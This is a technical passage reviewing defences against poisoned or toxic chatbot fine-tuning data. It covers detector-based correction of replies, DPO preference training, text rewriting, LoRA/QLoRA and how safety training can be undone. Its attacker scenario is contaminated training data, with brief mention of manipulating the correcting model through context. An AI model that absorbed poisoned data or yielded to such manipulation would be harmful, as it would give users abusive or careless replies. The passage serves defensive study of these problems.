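A low RTR also makes the canned reply look better than it is. If a user asks whether suicide is the only way out, "I'm not sure what to say" isn't abusive, so the evaluator probably won't flag it. But the reply does nothing about the danger, and that failure is what makes a reply toxic in the "ignoring risk" class. A contextual reply can at least respond to what the user wrote. Contextual correction scored at least as high as canned correction on an automatic measure of coherence in 17 of the 18 combinations.

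The better choice therefore depends on the chatbot. A shop's customer-support bot loses little by declining to discuss an insult, and the canned reply is reliable and easy to produce. For a companionship or counselling service, the canned reply is a poor answer to the messages that matter most, so contextual correction is worth using even if it needs further training to lower the RTR.

### Adding safety examples instead

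Before researchers tried correcting toxic examples one by one, a common approach was to mix general safety examples into the fine-tuning data. Each example pairs a dangerous or abusive prompt, which the developer has collected elsewhere, with a safe answer. In *Mimicking User Data*, Eiras, Petrov and colleagues (2024) matched the format and prompt style of the safety examples to the rest of the dataset. They found that this restored safety more effectively than existing methods. They studied compliance with harmful requests, not toxicity.

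The main advantage of safety examples is that they don't require a detector. But the toxic examples stay in the data and compete with them, and the developer has to guess what kinds of messages to include. Corrected replies avoid this guesswork because their contexts come from the contaminated dataset. If an attacker uses an unusual kind of insult and the detector flags it, the chatbot will be trained on a good reply to that kind of insult.

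Developers could also combine the two methods. Because Perspective misses most replies that ignore risk, they could add conversations in which someone responds well to a distressed user. Cheruvu and colleagues did not test this combination.

### Rewriting the toxic text itself

Another approach is to rewrite the toxic text so that it keeps its meaning but loses its abuse. Shao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Detoxification for LLM*, do this to a collection of hate speech before a model trains on it. Their method has three steps:

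1. A language model, Qwen2.5 with three billion weights, receives the text and a prompt to rewrite it without the toxicity.
2. While it writes, a second and smaller model, which the researchers have trained on the hate speech, helps to steer it away from toxic words.
3. The method produces several versions and keeps the one with the best balance of low toxicity and similarity to the original.

In the second step, the method compares the two models' predictions for each new token. If δ is a measure of how much they differ, the strength of the intervention is

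α = ln(1 + δ) / (1 + ln(1 + δ)).

When the models nearly agree, α is close to zero and the method barely affects the rewriting model. With δ at 0.1, α is about 0.09, and with δ at 2 it is about 0.52. The method then finds the tokens that the toxic model favours most strongly compared with the rewriting model, and lowers their scores. With a larger α, it lowers the scores of more tokens, and by a larger amount.

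The third step draws three versions at each of six levels of randomness. Each version gets the score

score = 0.5 × (1 − toxicity) + 0.5 × similarity.

A version with a toxicity of 0.1 and a similarity of 0.7 scores 0.80, so it beats one with a toxicity of 0.4 and a similarity of 0.9, which scores 0.75. The toxicity values come from Detoxify, a publicly available classifier.

Shao and colleagues fine-tuned several models on 640 of the rewritten texts. They then had each model continue toxic and harmless statements about various groups, 25 times per statement. The table shows how often at least one of the 25 continuations was toxic, for types of prejudice that the rewritten texts covered. UNIDETOX, an earlier method, trains a model on synthetic non-toxic text.

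| Model | Original model | After UNIDETOX | After training on rewritten text |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | 54% | 42% | 18% |
| LLaMA2-7B | 59% | 28% | 16% |
| OPT-6.7B | 79% | 26% | 16% |
| Falcon-7B | 59% | 31% | 13% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 39% | 38% | 20% |
| LLaMA3.1-8B | 55% | 35% | 20% |

The paper's abstract gives GPT2-XL's improvement as a fall from 0.42 to 0.18, but 0.42 is the result for UNIDETOX, and the original model's figure was 0.54. GPT2-XL's rate on statements prejudiced against disabled people also fell, from 40% to 19%, even though the researchers had left this kind of prejudice out of the training texts.

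These results have limited relevance to contaminated fine-tuning data. They compare the finished models with the original models, not with models trained on the raw hate speech, so they do not show how much harm the rewriting prevented. Detoxify was also used both to help choose the rewritten texts and to evaluate the finished models, so any toxicity it tends to miss could have gone undetected at both stages.

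The steering in the second step mattered most for GPT2-XL. Its rate was 48% without the steering or the choice between versions, and adding the steering alone lowered it to 26%. For LLaMA2-7B, the rate was 25% with the prompt alone and 16% with the version in the table. An older steering method did slightly better than either, at 15%. Depending on the model, a developer might therefore get much of the benefit from a simple prompt.

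The more basic problem is that rewriting preserves a statement's meaning, which can itself be harmful. In one rewritten text, a bookseller politely explains that he feels uneasy when a Black man enters his shop. The swearing is gone, but a chatbot that learned to talk like this would still be expressing prejudice. Rewriting also does little for a reply that is toxic only in context. If a user proposes something racist and the reply is "yes", a rewrite that preserves the meaning is still a "yes". A corrected reply avoids both problems because its writer can reject what the original said.

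### Rewriting the model's own output

Zhang, Jiang and Zou (2026), in *Cleansing the Artificial Mind*, apply rewriting to the text a model generates, not to the conversations it was trained on. The model first writes freely, then marks expressions in its own text that it considers toxic. The most frequent ones form a list of warning signs. Whenever the model later produces one of these, it stops to judge whether the sentence is toxic and, if so, rewrites it and continues from the new version. The researchers save each toxic sentence with its rewrite, then use Direct Preference Optimization to train the model to prefer the rewrite.

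They tested the method with prompts from ToxiGen, a machine-generated dataset of mostly implicit hate speech. The share of outputs that Perspective scored as toxic fell from 39.5% to 20.0% for Llama-3.1-8B, from 33.7% to 8.0% for Llama-3.2-3B, and from 37.1% to 13.7% for Qwen2.5-7B. Training the same models on ParaDetox, a dataset of rewrites from an earlier project, helped less, with the share falling only to 27.8% for Llama-3.1-8B and 33.6% for Qwen2.5-7B.

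Perspective scored no more than 0.02% of the rewrites as toxic for any of the models, but Llama-3.1-8B still gave toxic outputs to a fifth of the test prompts after training on them.

Zhang and colleagues' rewrites also stayed less close in meaning to the originals than those in ParaDetox, with a similarity of 0.79 compared with 0.93, where 1 means the same meaning. The researchers accepted this because rewriting whole sentences gave more natural text than swapping individual words.

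A developer could use the method on a chatbot after fine-tuning it on untrusted data, but the model re-examines a sentence only if it contains a word from the list. It would therefore miss a cheerful reply to someone who is giving away their belongings if the reply contained no such word.

### When the correction is the problem

Unlike deletion, replacement adds new text to the training data, and that text can have its own faults. The Optimus experiments measured the combined effect on the finished chatbot and did not isolate these faults.

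In contextual correction, the chatbot learns from replies that LLaMA-2-Chat wrote, so it learns that model's standard of empathy and any bias in how it treats different groups or opinions. Because LLaMA-2-Chat is instructed to be non-judgemental, it may respond to a prejudiced remark by reassuring the user that their feelings are understandable, which is close to agreeing. In the offensive category, the same LLaMA-2-Chat 13B model both flagged the examples and wrote the corrections, so it may have missed the same kind of harm in both steps. An attacker can also try to manipulate the correcting model through the context it is given.

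Corrected replies can make a chatbot repetitive. At its average accuracy, the detector would correctly flag about 10,300 examples in the offensive training set and mistakenly flag about 570 harmless ones. Canned correction would then put the same reply in about 27% of the 40,000 training examples. Contextual replies vary more, but they all come from one model with one set of instructions, so they may share a tone and recurring phrases.

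Shao and colleagues warn that stronger detoxification can have a similar effect, making a model's output more conservative and formulaic. After training on their rewritten texts, GPT2-XL used about half as many distinct word pairs relative to the length of its output. The rewritten texts had slightly more varied word pairs than the originals, so a developer who checks only the training data could miss the model's loss of variety.

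Deletion and replacement also differ in what happens when the detector flags a harmless example by mistake. Deleting the example leaves the chatbot with one fewer conversation to learn from, while replacing it teaches the chatbot a new answer to a harmless message. Suppose someone mentions that their mother is in hospital and the detector wrongly flags the kind reply. Canned correction would teach the chatbot to respond that it doesn't know what to say. A contextual correction would probably also be kind, so the mistake would matter much less.

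When toxicity is rare, a detector's precision falls, so most of the corrections can replace replies that were fine. In the specialised experiment, about 23% of the corrections would have done this. If only 1% of the examples were toxic, more than three quarters would.

A developer who expects little toxicity could reduce this problem by replacing the replies in examples that the refusal classifier rates as very likely to be unsafe, and deleting the examples that score only just above the threshold. This would keep most of the useful corrections, though Cheruvu and colleagues did not try it. Reading a sample of the deleted examples would show whether the classifier was removing too many ordinary conversations about one subject.

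## Training the model to prefer the corrected reply

When a developer replaces a toxic reply, ordinary fine-tuning trains the chatbot only on the corrected reply, so the chatbot gets no direct signal to avoid the original. Cheruvu and colleagues therefore add a last stage of training. They pair each corrected reply with the reply it replaced and use Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) to make the chatbot prefer the correction.

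Each pair consists of a corrected reply c and a toxic reply t to the same context X. For the user who complained about a slow colleague and called people from small villages dim, c is the reply that sympathises but disagrees, and t is "Ha, they really are." The detector's flag already marks t as the reply to reject, so nobody has to rank the two.

The detector's mistakes carry over into the preference pairs. With the refusal classifier, nearly a quarter of the pairs in the specialised category would train the chatbot away from a reply that was fine.

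### From a reward to a loss

DPO grew out of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a separate reward model gives each reply y a score r(X, y). The developer then looks for the language model p that maximises

average of r(X, y) − β × KL(p ‖ p_ref).

The reference model p_ref is a frozen copy of the language model from before this stage. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of ln[p(y | X) / p_ref(y | X)] over replies sampled from p. It is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities to replies and grows as those probabilities diverge, and β sets its weight. Without this penalty, the model could drift towards odd replies that the reward model scores too highly, or give one high-scoring answer to everything.

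Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, start from a known solution to this problem. The best possible model takes each reply's probability under the reference and multiplies it by a factor that grows with the reward:

p*(y | X) = p_ref(y | X) × e^(r(X, y) / β) / Z(X).

Z(X) is a constant that makes the probabilities of all possible replies add up to 1. If one reply's reward is 0.3 higher than another's, the ratio of its probability to the other's grows by a factor of e, or about 2.7, when β is 0.3. With β at 0.1, the factor would be about 20.

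Nobody can use this formula directly, because calculating Z(X) means adding up every possible reply. Rafailov and colleagues turn it around and solve for the reward:

r(X, y) = β × ln[p*(y | X) / p_ref(y | X)] + β × ln Z(X).

They combine this with the Bradley–Terry model, a common model of how people choose between two options. It makes the probability that someone prefers c to t depend only on the difference between the rewards:

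P(c preferred to t) = σ(r(X, c) − r(X, t)), where σ(m) = 1 / (1 + e^(−m)).

Both replies answer the same context, so the term with Z(X) is the same in both rewards and disappears in the subtraction. What remains contains only the language model and its reference. Training then makes the recorded preferences as probable as possible by reducing the loss

L = −ln σ(m), with

m = β × {ln[p(c | X) / p_ref(c | X)] − ln[p(t | X) / p_ref(t | X)]}.

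The margin m measures how much more the corrected reply's probability has grown than the toxic one's since training began. The developer needs no reward model, and the chatbot doesn't have to write any replies during training. As *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) notes, the loss still penalizes drifting because it measures both probabilities against the reference.

Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO on controlling sentiment in text, summarising and single-turn dialogue, using models of up to six billion parameters. DPO did at least as well as RLHF with a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm.

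### One pair, worked through

The table follows one pair with β set to 0.3, the value Cheruvu and colleagues used. The first two columns give the change in each reply's log-probability since the start of DPO, and the last gives σ(−m), which scales the pair's gradient.

| Stage | Corrected reply | Toxic reply | Margin | Loss | Weight σ(−m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of training | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.693 | 0.50 |
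| Corrected reply gains, toxic reply loses | +2 | −3 | 1.5 | 0.201 | 0.18 |
| Both replies lose | −1 | −6 | 1.5 | 0.201 | 0.18 |
| Toxic reply gains | −1 | +4 | −1.5 | 1.701 | 0.82 |

At the start, the chatbot and its reference are identical, so the margin is zero and the loss is −ln 0.5, or 0.693. In the second row, the corrected reply has become about 7.4 times as likely (e²) and the toxic one about a twentieth as likely (e⁻³). The margin is 0.3 × (2 + 3) = 1.5, and the loss falls to 0.201.

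The gradient, the direction in which the loss increases fastest, shows what each training step does:

∇L = −β × σ(−m) × [∇ln p(c | X) − ∇ln p(t | X)].

Training moves the model's parameters the opposite way, which makes the corrected reply more likely and the toxic reply less likely. The weight σ(−m) is large when the chatbot ranks the toxic reply above the corrected one and shrinks as the margin grows, so training concentrates on the pairs that the chatbot still gets wrong. Rafailov and colleagues found that removing σ(−m) from DPO could make the model's output degenerate.

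### When the corrected reply becomes less likely

The second and third rows of the table have the same loss, although the corrected reply has become less likely in the third. The loss depends only on the gap between the two changes, which is five in both rows. The probabilities of all possible replies must add up to 1, so if both of these replies become less likely, some other reply becomes more likely, and the loss does not determine which one.

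In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) use the term "likelihood displacement" for a fall in the preferred reply's probability. They consider it benign if the probability moves to replies that are just as good, and catastrophic if it moves to much worse ones.

They produced both kinds by training each model on a single prompt, which asked it to agree or disagree with a statement in one word. When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to as little as 0.03, but variants such as "yes" became more likely. When they trained OLMo-1B, a smaller model, to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as little as 0.01, and "Yes" became more likely.

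The cause is the similarity between the two answers. A language model represents each word by a list of numbers and scores the word by comparing that list with the model's internal state. Suppose that "No" is (−2, 0), "Never" is (−3, 1) and "Yes" is (2, 0). Training towards "No" and away from "Never" shifts the internal state in the direction of "No" minus "Never", which is (1, −1). Each word's score changes by the product of its own numbers with this shift, so "Never" loses 4, "No" loses 2 and "Yes" gains 2. The gap between "No" and "Never" widens as intended, but only the score for "Yes" rises. Real models use thousands of numbers per word, and training also changes those numbers, but Razin and colleagues find the same effect in their analysis.

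For longer replies, they measure similarity with the score

CHES = a · b − a · a,

where a is the sum of the model's internal states over the preferred reply and b is the same sum over the rejected one. They sorted the pairs in a public preference dataset by this score and trained models on groups of 512. The higher the score, the further the preferred replies' probability fell, and in the groups with low scores it rose. Counting how many characters differed between the two replies did not predict the outcome.

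The effect can undo safety training. Razin and colleagues had Llama-3-8B-Instruct write two answers to each prompt in a set of unsafe prompts, then trained it with DPO to prefer refusals. The model was already fairly cautious, so both answers were refusals for more than 70% of the prompts. After training, its refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. Gemma-2B-IT's fell from 80.5% to 54.8%.

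They found three ways to avoid the drop. Keeping only the 5% of pairs whose replies were least similar (adjusted for length) raised the refusal rate. Adding an ordinary fine-tuning term to the loss, which rewards the model for making the preferred reply likely regardless of the rejected one, also prevented the drop but improved refusals less. Training on a separate set of human-labelled pairs with clearly distinct answers made the preferred replies in those pairs more likely.

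Most pairs in Optimus should resemble that last set, since one reply is abusive, prejudiced or careless and the other is a deliberate correction. Pairs that come from false alarms are riskier. If the detector flags a kind reply to someone whose mother is in hospital, the contextual correction will be kind as well. DPO will then train the model to separate two very similar replies, which could remove some of the kindness they share.

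A low response toxicity rate (RTR) can't rule out displacement, because a model that gives bland replies instead of the corrected ones would also score low. A developer can check for displacement during training, since the library that Cheruvu and colleagues used records the average log-probability of the preferred replies. A steady fall is the warning sign, although some fall is common. According to the library's documentation, Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer*, DPO typically works more by making the rejected reply less likely than by making the preferred one more likely.

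### Low-rank adapters

Cheruvu and colleagues applied DPO only to the LLaMA-2 chatbot in their main experiments, because corrected data alone had been enough for BART and BlenderBot. As in the earlier fine-tuning, they trained a low-rank adapter instead of the whole model.

A language model consists largely of matrices of weights. A matrix W₀ with d rows and k columns turns a list of k numbers, x, into a list of d numbers. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) leaves W₀ unchanged and adds the output of two thin matrices, A and B:

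output = W₀x + (α / r) × BAx.

The r × k matrix A compresses x to r numbers, and the d × r matrix B expands those to d numbers. The rank r is much smaller than both d and k, and the constant α scales the adapter's contribution.

The two thin matrices contain r × (d + k) weights, as *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) sets out. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns and a rank of 64,

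weights in the full matrix = 4,096 × 4,096 = 16,777,216

weights in the adapter = 64 × (4,096 + 4,096) = 524,288.

The developer trains 3.1% as many weights. This also saves memory, because common training algorithms keep two running averages for every weight they adjust. But the adapter can change the matrix in at most 64 independent directions out of 4,096. This limit seems to matter little in practice. *LoRA* (2021), the paper that introduced the method, reports results as good as or better than full fine-tuning on four models. For GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights, the method cut the number of trained weights by a factor of 10,000 and the graphics card memory needed by a factor of three.

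### Four-bit weights and the training settings

The frozen weights still have to fit in memory. Seven billion weights take up 14 gigabytes at 16 bits each and 3.5 gigabytes at four bits. QLoRA, the version Cheruvu and colleagues used, stores them at four bits each and keeps the adapter at 16. At each step, the error signal passes back through the compressed weights to the adapter, the only part that changes.

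Four bits can distinguish only 16 values, so the choice of values matters. *QLoRA* (2023) chooses them by assuming that a model's weights follow a bell curve around zero. It spaces the values so that each represents an equal share of the weights, which puts them close together near zero and further apart at the extremes. Converting the compressed values back requires scaling constants, and QLoRA compresses these too. *Efficient Fine-Tuning Methods for Portuguese Question Answering* (2026) puts the saving from this at about 0.37 bits per weight, or roughly 0.3 gigabytes for a model of this size. QLoRA can also use the computer's main memory when the graphics card briefly runs short of memory.

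Developers still use these techniques to save money on hardware. According to *QLoRA Fine-Tuning of Ministral LLM for Sequence-to-Function Protein Annotation* (2026), which adapts a language model to describe proteins, the techniques have made it possible to fine-tune models with several billion weights on one ordinary graphics card.

Cheruvu and colleagues used a rank of 64 and an α of 16, so the adapter's output is multiplied by 0.25. They fine-tuned for three passes through the data with a learning rate of 0.0002. For DPO, they lowered the learning rate to 0.000005 and made two passes for the offensive category and three for the specialised one. A lower β or more passes reduces toxicity further but also somewhat reduces conversational quality.

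Preference training was a lighter adjustment than fine-tuning. The settings imply at least 256 examples per update of the weights, so three passes over the roughly 2,400 pairs in the specialised category come to about 30 updates at most, compared with up to about 250 in fine-tuning. The learning rate was also 40 times lower.

### Keeping the reference frozen

DPO needs the log-probability of both replies under the reference model. Rafailov and colleagues recommend a reference that has already had ordinary fine-tuning, and if none exists, they create one by fine-tuning on the preferred replies. Optimus fits this advice because its reference is the chatbot after fine-tuning on the corrected data, which includes all the preferred replies.

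Adapters make it easy to use the wrong reference model. The fine-tuned chatbot is the original LLaMA-2-Chat plus the adapter from the first stage. If the developer switches that adapter off to get the reference model, the reference is the original LLaMA-2-Chat, and DPO penalises the chatbot for everything it has learned from the developer's conversations.

An older version of Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer* describes three ways to keep the right reference when both stages train adapters:

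- Load the whole model twice, each time with the first adapter. This works but wastes memory.
- Merge the first adapter into the base model and train a new adapter on top. Switching off the new adapter then gives the correct reference. With QLoRA, however, merging into the uncompressed model costs 1–2% in performance and leads to more empty replies, while a more careful merge means compressing the model again.
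- Load the first adapter twice under different names, train one copy and leave the other alone. This uses only a little more memory than merging and avoids its problems.

A developer can also calculate the reference's log-probabilities once, before training, and store them, because the pairs and the reference don't change. In the current version of the library, the default reference is the model as it was before DPO began, which is what Optimus requires.

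### Toxicity after preference training

The table shows the LLaMA-2 chatbot's RTR on toxic contexts before and after DPO, for each combination of detector and correction.

| Detector and correction | Offensive, corrected data only | Offensive, after DPO | Specialised, corrected data only | Specialised, after DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal classifier, canned | 0.9% | 0.2% | 6.5% | 3.0% |
| Refusal classifier, contextual | 7.1% | 1.2% | 7.6% | 3.2% |
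| OpenAI moderation, canned | 7.3% | 2.8% | 14.4% | 6.8% |
| OpenAI moderation, contextual | 27.5% | 15.4% | 19.5% | 9.7% |
| Perspective, canned | 1.9% | 0.8% | 13.7% | 8.2% |
| Perspective, contextual | 14.9% | 6.2% | 16.9% | 7.7% |

A chatbot trained on clean data had an RTR of 8.8% in the offensive category and 13.1% in the specialised one. RTR was below those levels in six of the 12 cases before DPO and in 11 after it. DPO reduced toxicity in all 12 cases, by between 40% and 83%.

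The improvement matters most with the two moderation services. In the specialised category, DPO lowered the chatbot's toxicity from above the clean baseline to well below it with either service. With the refusal classifier, the chatbot had already met the goal before DPO, and a difference such as 0.2% versus 1.2% is weak evidence because the evaluator produces false positives.

The one failure, an RTR of 15.4%, came from OpenAI's service with contextual correction in the offensive category. The service missed about 5,400 toxic examples, and the chatbot trained on them. Their number can't fully explain the failure, because the RTR was only 2.8% with canned correction and the same missed examples, and 6.2% with contextual correction and Perspective, which missed slightly more. Perhaps the examples OpenAI's service missed were easier to imitate, and the varied contextual replies counteracted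 them less well than the canned reply did.

Chatbots trained with contextual correction were still more toxic than those trained with canned correction in five of the six comparisons, but DPO reduced the difference. The average gap across both categories and all three detectors shrank from about eight percentage points to under four. With the refusal classifier, the gap was one point or less. A developer who has a good detector can therefore choose replies that fit the conversation without giving up much safety.

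Cheruvu and colleagues also ran the full defence on clean data, where it lowered the RTR to 6.7% in the offensive category and 6.4% in the specialised one. Both figures are higher than the 1.2% and 3.2% it reached on contaminated data with the refusal classifier and contextual correction. They are higher because clean small talk contains almost no hostile or distressed messages, so the defence can build hardly any useful pairs from it.

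### Preference training without the corrected data

Cheruvu and colleagues tested whether fine-tuning on the corrected replies first is necessary when DPO already includes them. In the specialised category, they left the corrected replies out of the fine-tuning data and then applied DPO. Comparing the outcome with the earlier results for the refusal classifier shows how much each step contributes.

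| Fine-tuning data | Without DPO | With DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged examples deleted | 44.1% | 30.9% |
| Flagged replies replaced (contextual correction) | 7.6% | 3.2% |

DPO alone left the chatbot's toxicity far above the clean baseline of 13.1%. Replacing the replies produced most of the reduction, and DPO then removed more than half of the toxicity that remained. The results in the offensive category were similar.

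A possible reason is that DPO's loss raises the corrected reply's probability relative to where it started, so the result depends on the starting point. If training multiplied the odds of a decent reply by 7.4, a chatbot that gave such replies to half of all hostile messages would then give them to 88%, while one that gave them to 1% would reach only 7%. After deletion, every hostile message left in the data has a toxic reply, so the chatbot starts with a low probability of replying decently.

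Likelihood displacement may add to the problem. When DPO makes a flagged toxic reply less likely, other replies must become more likely, and in a chatbot trained on the 370 or so missed toxic examples, many of those may also be toxic. Fine-tuning on the corrected data first could shift more of that probability to non-toxic replies. Neither explanation has direct evidence, since the experiment measured only the final toxicity.

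DPO's short training may also have put it at a disadvantage. Cheruvu and colleagues chose a low learning rate and a few passes for a chatbot that was already close to the goal. Longer training might have lowered the 30.9%, but it would also have given the chatbot more time to drift.

### Where the pairs come from

Optimus takes its rejected replies from the contaminated dataset, so someone other than the chatbot wrote them. The chatbot has not trained on those replies and may have been unlikely to produce them. In Rafailov and colleagues' standard procedure, the reference model writes both replies and people choose the better one, so training acts on replies the model itself writes.

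Zhang and colleagues' self-rewriting method comes closer to this because the model writes both texts in each pair. They apply DPO directly to the instruction-tuned model, which also serves as the reference, without first fine-tuning it on the rewrites. An earlier method from 2024, which they list as DPO_Toxic, also used DPO against toxicity but depended on human intervention and outside components.

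They compared their pairs with other datasets by training the same models on each. Training Llama-3-8B on its own rewrites cut its share of toxic outputs from 38.3% to 21.5%. Training it on DetoxLLM, a dataset that ChatGPT generated, cut the share to 28.0%, and ParaDetox cut it to 30.1%. Each of the four models in the comparison had the lowest share of toxic outputs when trained on its own rewrites.

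In a separate test, they compared their method with CMD, which masks the toxic parts of a sentence and has an outside model rewrite it. Both methods started from the same 6,000 prompts. The share of toxic outputs from Llama-3.2-3B fell from 26.8% to 14.4% after training on CMD's pairs, and to 11.4% after training on the model's own rewrites.

ParaDetox's results may be weaker partly because its pairs are too similar. Its rewrites stay closer to the toxic originals than the models' own rewrites do, and Razin and colleagues found that DPO works poorly on pairs that are too alike. But the datasets also differ in subject and in who wrote the text, so the cause is uncertain. If similarity is part of the cause, a corrected reply that says something clearly different should work better for DPO than a politer version of the toxic remark.

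The percentages in the two projects are not comparable, because the models, prompts and toxicity measures differ and Zhang and colleagues had no contaminated dataset to defend against. Fine-tuning on corrected replies before DPO helped Optimus a lot, so it might also help Zhang and colleagues' method.

A developer could also add their idea to Optimus. After fine-tuning on the corrected data, the chatbot would answer each flagged context several times, and the detector would check the answers. Each toxic answer would become another rejected reply, paired with the existing correction for that context. DPO would then train the chatbot against the toxic replies it still gives, including those it learned from examples the detector missed. The extra pairs would be only as good as the detector, which may miss the same kinds of toxicity in the chatbot's answers as it did in the training data.

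## Whether preference training corrects what the detector missed

DPO uses only the examples that the detector flagged, so no preference pair trains the chatbot against the toxic replies it learned from the missed ones.

Cheruvu and colleagues argue that DPO corrects much of the toxicity the detector missed. They think the chatbot learns a general preference for the corrected kind of reply rather than just memorising the training pairs, so a detector that finds only some of the toxicity can still help against the rest. They cite Rafailov and colleagues' finding that models trained with DPO did well on inputs unlike their training data. But those models, unlike the chatbot in Optimus, had not already learned bad behaviour from the unfamiliar kind of input.

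### What has to be true

Suppose the detector flags a reply that agrees with an insult about people from small villages, but misses one that calls suicide a good option. DPO trains the chatbot against the reply about villagers. This makes the chatbot safer with a suicidal user only if the chatbot represents the two replies similarly, perhaps as unkind or careless, and DPO acts on that shared feature. DPO could instead teach something narrower, such as not agreeing with insults.

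The chatbot also needs to learn better replies. It would learn little about helping someone in danger from corrections that politely disagree with a prejudice, so it could become less likely to encourage suicide without getting better at noticing the risk.

Finally, DPO has to outweigh what the chatbot learned from the examples the detector missed. The reference model learned from them too, and the DPO loss does not directly reward departing from the reference model's behaviour in contexts unlike any of the preference pairs.

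### Toxicity by class

The two moderation services detect some classes of specialised toxicity much better than others, which allows a partial test. The table shows the LLaMA-2 chatbot's response toxicity rate (RTR) in each class, with contextual correction.

| Service | Class | Found by the service | RTR before DPO | RTR after DPO | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI moderation | Biased opinion | 84% | 5.9% | 1.7% | 71% |
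| OpenAI moderation | Agreeing with a toxic remark | 70% | 19.1% | 8.2% | 57% |
| OpenAI moderation | Ignoring risk | 37% | 34.3% | 20.4% | 40% |
| Perspective | Agreeing with a toxic remark | 84% | 8.9% | 3.0% | 67% |
| Perspective | Biased opinion | 51% | 15.0% | 4.2% | 72% |
| Perspective | Ignoring risk | 20% | 31.8% | 19.0% | 40% |

DPO reduced toxicity in every class, even where Perspective had missed most of the examples. If the training set has the same mix of classes as DiaSafety, it contains about 610 replies that ignore a risk, of which Perspective would find about 120. Training on those 120 pairs and the pairs from the other classes cut the RTR for ignoring risk by 40%. This is reasonable evidence that DPO's effect extends beyond the examples the detector found. It doesn't show that a class would improve if the detector found none of its examples, because every class here supplied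 some pairs.

DPO helped least with replies that ignore a risk. The same was true with canned correction, where it reduced their RTR by 29% to 36%, compared with 54% to 65% in the other classes. Low recall is one possible reason, but Perspective found only half of the biased opinions and DPO still reduced that class the most. Replies that ignore a risk may be harder to correct, because the chatbot has to notice a danger that the user may only hint at. Both services were worst at finding this class, so the results can't separate the two explanations.

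After the full defence with OpenAI's service, a fifth of the chatbot's replies to these contexts were still toxic. That rate is above the clean baseline of 13.1%, but the baseline covers all three classes together. Cheruvu and colleagues do not report how often the clean chatbot ignored risks, so it is unclear whether the defence met its goal for users in danger.

### Cutting recall to 15%

Cheruvu and colleagues also stress-tested the defence. The refusal classifier finds about 83% of the specialised examples. They artificially lowered its recall for one class at a time, then applied the full defence with contextual correction. The table shows the chatbot's overall RTR across all three classes.

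| Recall for the chosen class | Biased opinion | Ignoring risk | Agreeing with a toxic remark |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 13.6% | 9.8% | 46.0% |
| 25% | 13.9% | 8.3% | 37.6% |
| 35% | 12.9% | 9.6% | 28.7% |
| 45% | 10.4% | 8.2% | 28.3% |

With the classifier's usual recall, the RTR was 3.2%. All 12 results were at least 2.5 times that, so the defence did not fully make up for the missed examples in any class.

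The paper's abstract claims that Optimus works with "up to 85% degradation in Recall". That is the drop from perfect recall to 15%; from the classifier's usual 83%, the drop is 82%. The claim holds for ignoring risk, and roughly for biased opinion, where the RTR was within a point of the clean baseline. It fails for the largest class, agreeing with toxic remarks, where the RTR was three and a half times the clean baseline at 15% recall and more than twice at 45%. Cheruvu and colleagues point out that the RTR for this class is well below the 60% or so of an undefended chatbot, but their stated goal is the clean baseline.

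The overall RTR can also hide a problem in a small class. The class-by-class results for the moderation services imply that about 44% of the test contexts concern agreement, 29% biased opinion and 27% ignored risk. Let s be a class's share of the contexts, R the overall RTR and R₀ the RTR in the other two classes. Then

RTR in the class = (R − (1 − s) × R₀) / s.

If the other classes stayed at 3.2% when recall for ignoring risk fell to 15%, the RTR for ignoring risk would be (9.8 − 0.73 × 3.2) / 0.27, or about 28%. The chatbot would meet the overall goal while giving toxic replies in more than a quarter of the contexts where a user might be in danger. The same calculation gives about 39% for biased opinion.

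It gives about 100% for agreement. The chatbot is unlikely to have agreed with nearly every toxic remark, so the missed examples probably made it more toxic in the other classes too. If so, toxic behavior can spread between classes, and corrections might too.

The number of missed examples can't explain why the defence did so much worse when recall for agreement was low. Perspective missed about 970 of the 2,200 toxic examples, and the chatbot's RTR after the full defence was 7.7%. With recall for agreement at 15%, the refusal classifier would miss about 1,000, but the RTR was 46%. The main difference is that Perspective found most of the replies that agree with toxic remarks. Pairs from the other classes apparently did little to teach the chatbot to disagree.

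The stress test has no version without DPO, so it can't show how much of the protection came from DPO and how much from the corrected replies in the fine-tuning data. Cheruvu and colleagues also do not explain how they chose which examples to treat as missed. A real detector tends to miss subtle examples, which may be harder to correct using preference pairs made from obvious ones.

### What DPO changes inside a model

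Other researchers have looked inside models to see how DPO reduces toxicity. Much of a language model's computation happens in layers of neurons. Each neuron has a key k and a value v, both lists of numbers. The key determines how strongly the neuron responds to the model's current internal state x, and the neuron then adds its value to that state in proportion to the response:

m = f(k · x), amount added = m × v.

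*A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms* (Lee, Bai and colleagues, 2024) examined GPT-2 Medium, a small model from 2019. The researchers found neurons that push the model towards insults, swearing or sexual language. They then trained the model with DPO on pairs of toxic and ordinary continuations of Wikipedia sentences. On 1,199 prompts chosen to provoke toxic text, its average toxicity score from Perspective fell from 0.453 to 0.208.

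DPO barely changed the toxic neurons. It made tiny changes throughout the model that together shifted its internal state so that those neurons responded less. To check this, Lee and colleagues multiplied the keys of just seven toxic neurons by ten. The toxicity score returned to 0.458, which showed that the toxic features were still there.

Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024), in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, found that toxic neurons explain only a small part of the reduction. In the original versions of four models, including Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, they set the 256 neurons most closely associated with toxicity to their average activity after DPO. This reproduced between 2.5% and 24% of DPO's effect, depending on the model. The rest came from small shifts across all the neurons. Slightly more than half of the neurons shifted away from toxicity and the others shifted towards it, so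 the overall reduction was the net effect of many opposing changes.

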